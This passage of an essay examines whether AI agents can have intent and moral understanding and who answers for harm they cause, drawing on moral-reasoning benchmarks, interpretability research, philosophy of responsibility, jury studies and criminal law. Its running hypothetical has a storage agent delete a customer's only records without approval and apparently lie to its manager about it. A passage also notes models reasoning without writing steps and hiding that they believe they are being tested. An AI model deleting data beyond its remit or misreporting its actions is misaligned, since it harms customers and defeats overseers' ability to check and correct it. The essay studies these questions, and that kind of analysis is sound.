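| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores implied. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that rubrics be general enough to allow different good answers, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

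The last four rows of the table, which are for small models, suggest a more limited conclusion. Two of these models covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so listing considerations apparently takes little more than the general moral knowledge that even a small model picks up in training. The strong models scored about ten points or more above the weak ones on the open-ended answers, in which a model has to select and organise considerations. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a rubric demonstrates knowledge, while an open-ended answer demonstrates the ability to build an argument.

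They also report that, in 100 cases, eleven models together raised 2.26 points missing from the human rubrics for every point found only in those rubrics. Some caution is sensible because GPT-5.4 helped judge this comparison and also had the highest ratio, 4.44. Even so, each of the eleven models contributed more unique points than the humans did. The storage agent's underlying model would very probably mention the customer's loss if asked what was wrong with deleting the records.

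### Whether the reasons match the choices

Moral understanding requires an agent to be able to use the relevant considerations as well as know them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' choices fit the reasons they give. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 8B, and four versions of Qwen3 (235B Thinking, 80B, 32B and 30B Coder).

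Another model then sorted the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern avoiding punishment and serving oneself, the middle ones (3 and 4) social expectations and rules, and the top two abstract principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Some models gave these high-level justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners.

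The mismatch is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage may decide that a man should or shouldn't steal a drug to save his wife. It is therefore unclear how a choice alone can belong to a stage. Reasons and choices were also fairly strongly associated across the models. And a machine that learned from philosophers' writing might start with abstract principles, which wouldn't show that it fails to understand them.

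*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids such problems by testing only for consistency. Suppose a model choosing a military target judges that traumatising civilians is worse than damaging an ally's tanks, that damaging the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than traumatising civilians. The model may justify each judgment eloquently, but no ranking of the three wrongs fits all three judgments.

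The team gave GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each model judged twelve sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking of values, but the model gave at least 90% probability to the answers that fitted in only eight of them. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with ten of its twelve sets fitting a ranking and six of those meeting the 90% threshold.

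Reversing the order of the two options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. A reasonable judge might rank loyalty above fairness in one case and below it in another because the details differ, but not because the options are listed in a different order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A survey that reports only averages could therefore suggest that a model has values it doesn't consistently apply.

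The models may still be able to weigh values to some degree. The team switched off step-by-step reasoning and read each choice from the first word of the answer, and models can reach different conclusions when they reason first. People's moral choices also sometimes reverse with framing and order. Wasson and colleagues point out that consistency would not prove competence either, since a process with no moral content could also produce a stable ranking.

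These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Lazar found that models are good at naming moral considerations, and Kasat's team found that models' style of justification hardly varies from one dilemma to another. Their choices are much less consistent, at least under the conditions Wasson's and Libert's teams tested. If models give the same lofty reasons for choices that change with the wording, the reasons probably don't fully explain the choices. An agent could write an excellent account of why deleting the records was wrong and still delete them if the instruction were worded slightly differently.

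### Behaviour, stated reasoning and internal activity

Three kinds of evidence bear on both questions, but investigators have to look for different things in each.

| Evidence | For intent | For moral understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under changed conditions | Whether the agent stops when the outcome is certain anyway or no longer benefits it | Whether its choice changes with morally relevant details and stays the same when irrelevant ones change |
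| Stated reasoning | Whether its plan includes the outcome as a goal or a necessary step | Whether it gives the right reason in a new case and acts accordingly |
| Internal activity | Whether it represents the outcome as a target, and whether altering that representation changes its plan | Whether it represents what makes the act wrong, and whether altering that representation changes its choice |

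Changing the incentives is especially useful for separating the two questions. Suppose investigators offer the storage agent the same reward for keeping the folder as for deleting it. If it now keeps the folder, that shows it had deleted the folder for the reward, but not whether the customer's loss ever affected its choices. To test that, they would have to hold the reward fixed and vary the harm, for instance by comparing how the agent treats records the customer needs with how it treats records the customer has thrown away.

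The reasoning that many models write out before they act is the easiest evidence to read. A note such as "no backup exists, so the customer will lose this data" would be good evidence that the model foresaw the harm. But the absence of such a note proves little, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Kasat and colleagues cite research showing that even models built for reasoning often write explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers.

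This evidence is also getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that as models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators will therefore depend more on internal activity, the large sets of numbers that a model computes as it works.

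### Reading a model's internal activity

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into text. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about the original snapshot.

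Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In principle, the same method could reveal that an agent expected a customer to lose its records, even if the agent never wrote this down. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could contain a plausible but false detail that does not hurt the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

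Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems built on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translated thought is therefore a lead for investigators to confirm by other means, such as rerunning the agent under changed conditions. Other tools have similar limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The earlier version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added enough noise to corrupt the result.

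A complete explanation of how a model reaches its decisions is further away. Lindsey's team has shifted from that aim to work with nearer-term safety benefits. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith and co-authors explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Researchers have found moral concepts inside models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed text about different kinds of wrong, such as cruelty, unfairness or disloyalty, and about breaches of convention. For each moral concern, they subtracted the average activity for the other kinds of text from the average for that concern, which gave a direction in the model's internal space that represented it. These directions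 also identified the concerns that people had labelled in Reddit posts. When the team added a direction to a model's activity as it ran, its moral answers shifted in the expected way.

This is good evidence that the models do more than match surface phrases. They separate moral concerns from one another and from convention, and these internal distinctions affect what they say. But a system built only to predict what people will call wrong would need the same concepts. Levy's anthropologist, who can predict a community's moral judgments without sharing any of them, must also tell cruelty from disloyalty. A more informative experiment would weaken the storage agent's representation of the customer's loss while it is doing its job. If that made the agent more likely to delete the folder, the loss must have been counting against deletion. Yu's team tested moral judgments, so their results don't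 show whether the same concepts restrain an agent when it acts.

### Whether understanding needs feeling

Some philosophers think that no such experiment could show moral understanding in a system that feels nothing. Carissa Véliz defended this view in a 2021 paper on "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would keep promises, condemn cruelty and apologise for its mistakes, but nothing would matter to it, and Véliz argues that algorithms are like this. She thinks one must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to inflict it. In her view, values are only items on a list for a system without feeling, perhaps weighted by importance. Such a system cannot value anything, she argues, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

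If Véliz is right, whether AI systems can have moral understanding depends on whether they can be conscious. Alexander Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that no AI or other computational system will ever be conscious, according to 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*. Together, the two claims would rule out moral understanding in any future computational AI system, however well it behaved. Both claims are controversial, and someone could accept either without the other.

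Functionalists reply that mental states are defined by what they do. On this view, a system understands that an act is wrong if it can recognise what makes the act wrong, apply that to new cases, and let it guide its choices. Whether the system also feels something is a separate question. Hills's account of moral understanding fits this reply well, because she describes a set of abilities and does not include feeling among them.

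Human examples give the functionalists some support. A man who has never been a refugee or lost a child can understand why it is wrong to drive people from their homes or separate them from their children. People with psychopathic traits, who feel less for others, do almost as well as anyone else on most tests of moral judgment. Véliz can answer that all these people have suffered in some way and can extend what they know from their own case to others, which an AI without experience cannot do. Sliwa's point that people who have been humiliated may understand humiliation better also supports her view, although it shows only that experience can deepen understanding, not that understanding requires it.

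Functionalists can then ask what an unfeeling system would be unable to do. If it would miss certain harms or give them too little weight, researchers can test for that, and the lack of feeling would explain an observable failure. If it would do everything that a person with moral understanding does, its lack of feeling gives no reason to expect worse behaviour from it. Véliz would still deny that it acts for moral reasons, which could matter a great deal to whether it deserves blame but not to whether the customer's records were safe with it.

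## Who should answer for harm done by an AI that has goals but may lack moral understanding?

The customer whose records the storage agent deleted could complain to the developer that built the agent, the storage firm that deployed it, or the manager who told it to cut costs. None of them chose those records for deletion or knew that the agent would delete them. The agent chose them, but may not have understood why deleting them was wrong.

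### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that cases like this can leave nobody responsible. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens. Somebody usually meets these conditions when an ordinary product causes harm. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

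A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The system learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if its design has no faults.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three. Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

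1. People are responsible for what a system does only if they can predict and control it.
2. Developers and deployers cannot predict or control some of what a sufficiently autonomous system does.
3. So they are not responsible for those acts.
4. The system is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap. The Irish Times (2023) reports his more recent view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

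The first premise is doubtful because it leaves open how precisely people must be able to predict an outcome. An artillery officer cannot predict where every shell will land, but Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible for the stray ones because he took that risk by firing. Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its target. It isn't obvious why this excuses an officer who knew the weapon might choose badly. Likewise, the storage firm couldn't have known which folder its agent would delete. But it let a cost-cutting agent delete data and could have expected the agent to delete something important sooner or later.

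### Answering for the risk

Some philosophers conclude that people who knowingly run such a risk are responsible for what follows. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) summarises two versions of this view. Sætra argues that people who deploy systems they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to do so. Johnson argues that gaps in responsibility will arise only if designers allow them to. MacIntosh (2017) sees little philosophically new here, because morality and law already have well-understood ways of dealing with tasks that people delegate to agents they don't directly control.

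In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher objects that it would be unfair to call everyone who releases an autonomous machine reckless, since people don't treat the makers of other useful devices that way. Large teams also build these machines, so each person's share of any blame may be small. Causing harm recklessly is usually less blameworthy than causing the same harm on purpose. Sparrow's officer may have been reckless to send out the aircraft, but a human pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal. Blaming the officer for recklessness leaves nobody to blame for the deliberate killing.

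Sometimes nobody has even taken an unreasonable risk. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. If patients are better off with the system and everyone knows its limits, a false alarm may be nobody's fault. Matthias also gives a precedent without a learning machine, in which a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society accepts such a loss as an accident and shares the cost. Having nobody to blame is a problem only if somebody did wrong or the victim goes without help.

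### Supplying the missing judgment

Deployers have a further duty if their agent lacks moral understanding. Such an agent may obey a ban on deleting files and still destroy them by overwriting them. Deployers therefore have to supply the judgment it lacks, by restricting what it can do or having a person approve any step that could seriously hurt someone.

On this view, the storage firm is at fault because it let the agent delete data without approval. That failure is the firm's own, so holding the firm responsible doesn't require showing that it shares the agent's guilt. The Path Model supports the same conclusion, since the firm had an obligation to protect the records and an easy way to do so.

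Sparrow compares such AIs to child soldiers, who can pursue aims and choose whom to shoot but cannot understand the full moral significance of killing. Sparrow thinks this makes responsibility hard to assign, because their commanders do not control what they do. Yet a commander seems more culpable for giving a gun to someone he knows can't judge when to use it. Sparrow could reply that the commander is responsible for arming the child but not for each killing. Even so, arming a child is a grave wrong, and the commander can answer for the deaths it made likely.

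People can't always supply judgment while a system is running. Sparrow expects air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and the cancer system is useful because no expert is there to check it. In such cases, deployers have to judge beforehand whether to give the system the task at all. Required approval can also be a formality. An employee who has to approve hundreds of deletions a day can't consider each one properly, and it would be unfair to blame her as if she had.

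### Holding the AI partly responsible

The AI could be included among those responsible because it made the choice. Sparrow assumes that, to the extent that an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But holding one party responsible does not have to reduce another's responsibility. If two burglars plan and carry out a break-in together, each is responsible for it, and catching one does not make the other less guilty. Someone could therefore hold an AI partly responsible without excusing its developer or deployer.

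One way to hold AI systems themselves legally responsible is to make some of them legal persons. Lima and colleagues discuss a European proposal that would require autonomous systems to make good the damage they caused. Supporters note that corporations are already legal persons, and argue that liability could give machines a realistic motive to behave well. Opponents reply that machines have no assets to pay with, and that the arrangement could shield the people who ought to pay. Someone could set up a fund for each machine, but the money would still have to come from people or companies.

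Moral responsibility is harder to establish. *‘Hard AI Crime’* argues that some advanced AI agents could plausibly have the intent that a crime requires, but that culpability also requires the capacities of a moral agent. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) says that responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and that AI systems have none of these. Killoran and Park are too quick to rule out intention, given the evidence that models choose means to a goal. But if moral understanding is necessary, its absence is enough to support their conclusion that AI systems are not morally responsible.

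Scanlon and Talbert would not require the AI to understand a moral demand, but they would still need to show that its choice expressed something like contempt for the customer. Functionalists could hold an AI partly responsible even if it felt nothing. But current models are weak candidates by their standard too, because rewording a problem can change what the models choose.

### Punishment and the capacity to suffer

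Even if an AI were partly responsible, people might be unable to punish it. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, restricting its movements, damaging it or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people had to take seriously. They would also have to feel that they had wronged the robot and owed it something if it later turned out to be innocent.

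A machine that people could punish in this sense would therefore be a moral patient. Sparrow points out that this would defeat the purpose of robot soldiers, which is to fight without risking lives that matter. Punishment also requires more than the ability to suffer. Child soldiers can suffer, but he thinks they are unfit for punishment because they can't understand how it relates to what they did. An AI might be unfit for punishment because it feels nothing, lacks moral understanding, or both.

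Other ways of responding to a harmful AI require less of it.

| Response | What the AI must be like |
|---|---|
| Punishment as deserved suffering | It is culpable and can suffer |
| Deterrence | It can expect a penalty and change its plans to avoid it |
| Correction, such as retraining | Its developers can change how it behaves |
| Shutdown | It is dangerous enough to justify stopping it |

The case for correcting an AI or shutting it down doesn't depend on whether it is guilty or can feel, because the purpose is to prevent more harm. If the AI were a moral patient, its interests would count against treating it carelessly, but it still wouldn't be wrong to stop it if it were dangerous, just as it isn't wrong to quarantine a blameless person with a serious contagious disease.

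### The retribution gap

Prevention may not satisfy people who have suffered harm. Danaher argues that people naturally look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, and cites evidence that they will punish others for breaking group norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He expects that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish someone. But the robots will lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will then want to punish but have no fitting target, a mismatch he calls the retribution gap. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley discusses a related objection to military robots, that their use could leave no appropriate subject of punishment.

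Danaher thinks it is easier to compensate victims than to find someone who deserves punishment, because insurance can pay a victim even if nobody is at fault. He considers making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. That might make companies more careful, but it could also punish people unfairly. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although he was allegedly unaware of them.

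A believer in deserved punishment could object that there is no gap here, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but thinks people's frustrated desire to punish is dangerous in itself. They may turn on a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. Companies could even design robots to draw blame away from themselves. Danaher also sees an opportunity for those who want the law to focus less on retribution and more on reducing harm.

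Lima and colleagues tested whether people want to punish machines. They gave 3,315 Americans a story, set in medicine or war, in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm. On what was in effect a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the punishment machines deserved at 1.42 on average, compared with 2.41 for humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans.

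Those who read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a five-point scale centred on zero. On average, they doubted that punishment would provide retribution (−0.89) or deter future offences (−0.75), but they thought the machine could learn from its wrongs (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation. A further sample of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, gave similar results.

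Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish AI even though they doubt that punishment would work. The contradiction is somewhat weaker than the averages suggest, because many participants wanted no punishment for the AI. Participants with more faith in deterrence or retribution tended to want more punishment, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28 respectively.

Participants' belief that a machine could learn was almost uncorrelated with their desire to punish it (−0.02), which suggests that they did not say "punish" to mean "correct". They may instead want to express disapproval or teach other people a lesson, but the survey did not ask about these motives. Participants also held the machine's human and corporate associates responsible, so wanting to punish an AI doesn't mean wanting to excuse everyone else.

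### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, because the system is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how people who blame an AI respond when they learn this. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, each of whom judged two of four stories about unintentional harm. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that built and deployed the AI, the user and the AI. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

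In one story that closely resembles the storage case, an electronics seller and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the seller's data is on the server. The server is full, so the AI deletes old order records without asking, and the seller loses $100,000. The seller had ignored two emails recommending a free backup.

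Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants gave it some fault in 37% of the judgments about the deleted data and 40% of those about an AI that leaked an author's manuscript. They did so less often in the two stories in which the deploying company had not contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had acted "without checking with anyone first".

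These participants may not have thought that the AI understood right from wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had taught them to look for careless conduct that caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A person can apply that test to a machine's behaviour without believing that the machine has any moral understanding, and nobody asked participants whether they thought the AI had any.

The share of fault participants assigned to the AI was also at most weakly correlated with how much agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) they saw in AI, and neither correlation was reliably different from zero. This seems to conflict with studies in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the stories. Two-thirds of participants also gave those systems the lowest possible rating on both questions about feeling,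 so there was little variation in those ratings to relate to blame.

To see where the AI's share went, Nguyen and colleagues compared each participant's two answers. In the manuscript story, three participants began with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. If the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, the whole 15% should go to the deployer, giving 10, 55 and 35. Fault that goes elsewhere is "absolute leakage". If *a* is the AI's original share and Δ is the change in another party's share, then:

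absolute leakage = Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = *a* − Δ(deployer)

Participants might instead remove the AI and keep everyone else's shares in the same proportions. Each party's new share would then be:

100 × original share ÷ (100 − *a*)

The victim's share would be 100 × 10 ÷ 85, or about 11.8%, the deployer's 47.1% and the user's 41.2%. "Proportional leakage" is the total amount by which the victim's and the user's new shares exceed these figures. The table shows what the three participants did.

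| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 kept the original proportions, apart from rounding. P033 added 15 points to the victim and 10 to the user, a total of 25 points of absolute leakage, and took 10 points from the deployer.

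These differences affect how much the victim, an author who lost a $100,000 book deal, could recover. If a court deducted his own share of the fault, he could recover $90,000 under P167's division but only $75,000 under P033's. If each defendant also had to pay only its own share and the user had no money, he would get $55,000 under P167's division or $30,000 under P033's.

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 of the judgments that passed the check. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of these (73%). The extra fault went to the user alone in 31 cases, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of the 95 cases where it could be calculated (27%).

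The 73% figure includes people like P099, who did not change their view of how the other parties compared. It matters mainly to those who think the deployer should answer for everything its AI does. The 27% figure is better evidence that some people turn against the victim or the user when they can no longer blame the AI. Even this figure may be too high, because some participants may have changed their minds only because they took a second look, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still available. All the participants had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together.

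Nguyen and colleagues connect leakage to what Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to a machine takes too much of the blame for its failures. They suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from either. This would help when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

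One objection is that jurors might invent fault in an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. In the last stage of the study, some participants learned a rule under which a small shift in the division of fault could cross a threshold and greatly change the payout. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. But one participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly the 51% needed to make it pay the other parties' shares too, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, which the story did not mention.

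### What the algorithm decided and what the company knew

A 2023 lawsuit shows how easily attention can shift from a company to its software. Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, a large American insurer. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health plans run by private insurers, mainly for older people. According to Killoran and Park, the families alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that patients needed after leaving hospital. They also alleged that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal.

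UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still in progress when Killoran and Park wrote about it in April 2026.

Killoran and Park warn that institutions can deflect blame by saying that the algorithm made the decision. Yet they themselves write that physicians had approved the care "but nH Predict denied it". This wording presents the software as the decision-maker, which UnitedHealth disputes. It also directs readers' attention to what went wrong inside the algorithm. The more serious allegation is that people knew most of the denials were wrong and expected few patients to challenge them.

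Neither side's account of the case implies a responsibility gap. If the families are right, people at UnitedHealth foresaw the harm and could understand why it was wrong, so it makes no difference whether nH Predict had goals or understood anything. If UnitedHealth is right, its reviewers made the decisions and can explain them.

Killoran and Park think people shouldn't ignore public anger at an AI, because it can point to what failed. Patients who complain that nobody could explain a denial may have found a lack of transparency, and staff who say they couldn't overrule the software may have found a lack of human control. In the UnitedHealth dispute, investigators could check how often reviewers departed from the tool's predictions and what happened to them when they did. They would also need to know where the 90% figure comes from. If it is the share of appeals that succeeded, it covers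 only the few patients who appealed, whose cases may have been stronger than the rest. The company's responsibility depends on who there had seen the figure and what they did about it.

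## Can the law judge intent and moral understanding separately?

Criminal courts already judge the two separately when the defendant is human. One set of rules defines the state of mind a crime requires, called mens rea. Separate rules on capacity excuse some people who could not understand that what they did was wrong, so a defendant can have the mens rea for murder and still not be guilty of it.

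### How the law grades intent and foresight

The four levels of guilty mind that Shen and colleagues tested on lay people come from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*. The table applies them to a human employee who deletes the storage customer's folder.

| Level | What the Code requires for a harmful result | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | She wants the records gone so that the customer will leave |
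| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wants the disk space, but has looked for a backup and found none |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | She suspects that there is no backup and deletes the folder without looking |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | It never occurs to her that this might be the only copy |

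Purpose is intent, while knowledge and recklessness are degrees of foresight. Proof of a higher level also counts as proof of any lower one, so an employee who destroyed the records on purpose can't escape a charge of recklessness by saying she was certain of the result. Jurors may struggle with the middle levels, since lay people have trouble telling knowing harm from reckless harm.

None of the levels requires the accused to understand that the act is wrong. A poisoner who sincerely sees nothing wrong with killing still kills purposely. Under the Code, prosecutors also don't normally have to prove that the accused knew the act was illegal. Recklessness and negligence compare the accused with a law-abiding or reasonable person, but that comparison sets a standard for him and doesn't test whether he understands that the act is wrong. The Code also allows some offences, mostly minor, that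 require no guilty state of mind.

### Who can understand that an act is wrong

The M'Naghten test excuses a defendant if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing, or from knowing that it was wrong. The first condition overlaps with mens rea, because someone who doesn't know he is shooting a person can't intend to kill one. But not knowing that the act was wrong can excuse even a defendant who had every state of mind the offence requires.

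The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code sec. 4.01* offers a broader test. It excuses people who, because of a mental disease or defect, lack "substantial capacity" to appreciate that their conduct is criminal or wrongful, or to obey the law. A person can qualify without having lost that capacity entirely. The Code lets each state choose between "criminality" and "wrongfulness", and the word "appreciate" suggests more than knowing that an act is on a list of forbidden acts.

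The section doesn't cover an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), many states follow the Code in using such an exclusion to stop psychopaths from raising the defence. They do this without deciding whether a particular psychopath can understand why his act was wrong.

In New South Wales, children under ten can't be guilty of a crime, and the law presumes the same of children aged 10 to 13. To overcome that presumption, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the act was seriously wrong morally, not merely naughty.

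The High Court of Australia's *RP v The Queen* (2016) shows how hard it can be to prove that a child knew an act was seriously wrong. A boy of about eleven and a half had sexually assaulted his younger brother. He used force, saw his brother's distress, covered his brother's mouth, stopped when an adult came home and told his brother to say nothing. The trial judge concluded from this that the boy knew he was doing something seriously wrong. All five High Court judges disagreed and acquitted him.

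The judges held that no court may infer moral knowledge from the act alone, however obviously wrong the act is. They accepted that the surrounding circumstances can count as evidence, but pointed out that children also hide things they think are only naughty. Justice Gageler thought the boy clearly understood that he would be punished if anyone found out, but Gageler still had a reasonable doubt about whether the boy understood how wrong the act was. The boy had very low intelligence, and the prosecution had offered no evidence about his schooling at that age or the home he grew up in.

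This reasoning applies to the storage agent's false report. If the agent lied to the manager to hide the deletion, it presumably expected her to object or undo its work. The lie would be good evidence of a plan and foresight, but it wouldn't show that the agent understood why the deletion was wrong.

The High Court also treated moral knowledge as specific to the act. A child who has possessions of his own is likely to understand that theft is wrong sooner than he understands that fraud or fare evasion is. Proof that the boy knew one offence was wrong would not have proved that he knew the others were.

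The presumption has been part of a statute in New South Wales since 1 March 2026. The Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026) explains that courts must consider what they know about the conduct, its circumstances, and the child's development, education and upbringing. The statute's example of a relevant circumstance is planning the act or taking steps to avoid detection. A court may also find that the conduct and circumstances are enough to rebut the presumption, without other evidence of the child's moral development.

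Parliament meant to preserve the test from *RP*, and the statute still forbids courts to infer knowledge from the act alone. But planning is much better evidence of intent than of moral understanding, so a court that relies heavily on planning could end up treating proof of intent as proof of moral understanding.

In 1954, the legal scholar Glanville Williams made a different objection to the presumption, observing that the more warped a child's moral standards are, the safer the child is from correction by the criminal law. The High Court replied that this doesn't make the rule outdated, since the "correction" in RP's case included a maximum sentence of 25 years and a place on an offenders' register.

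### Kahler v. Kansas

In *Kahler*, the Supreme Court decided whether a state may drop the moral half of the M'Naghten test. James Kahler's wife had filed for divorce and moved out with their three children. In 2009 he drove to her grandmother's house, where he shot and killed his wife, her grandmother and his two daughters but let his son run away.

Kansas allows defendants to argue that they lacked the mens rea for the crime because of mental illness, but being unable to tell right from wrong is not a defence there. Kahler tried to show that severe depression had kept him from forming an intent to kill, but the jury convicted him and imposed the death penalty. He argued that constitutional due process forbids a state to convict someone whose illness prevented him from telling right from wrong. The Supreme Court rejected his argument six to three.

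In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer compared two men with severe mental illness who each shoot and kill someone. The first thinks his victim is a dog. The second knows he is shooting a person but thinks a dog ordered him to do it. A Kansas jury must acquit the first man because he never intended to kill a human being, and must convict the second because he did.

States that keep the moral half of the test disagree about what "wrong" means. The majority counted 16 states in which it means illegal. The table therefore has two cases for Breyer's second man, according to what he believes about the law.

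| What the killer believes | "Wrong" means immoral | "Wrong" means illegal | Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is a dog | Acquitted | Acquitted | Acquitted |
| A dog ordered the killing, so it is right and legal | Acquitted | Acquitted | Convicted |
| A dog ordered the killing, so it is right, though illegal | Acquitted | Convicted | Convicted |

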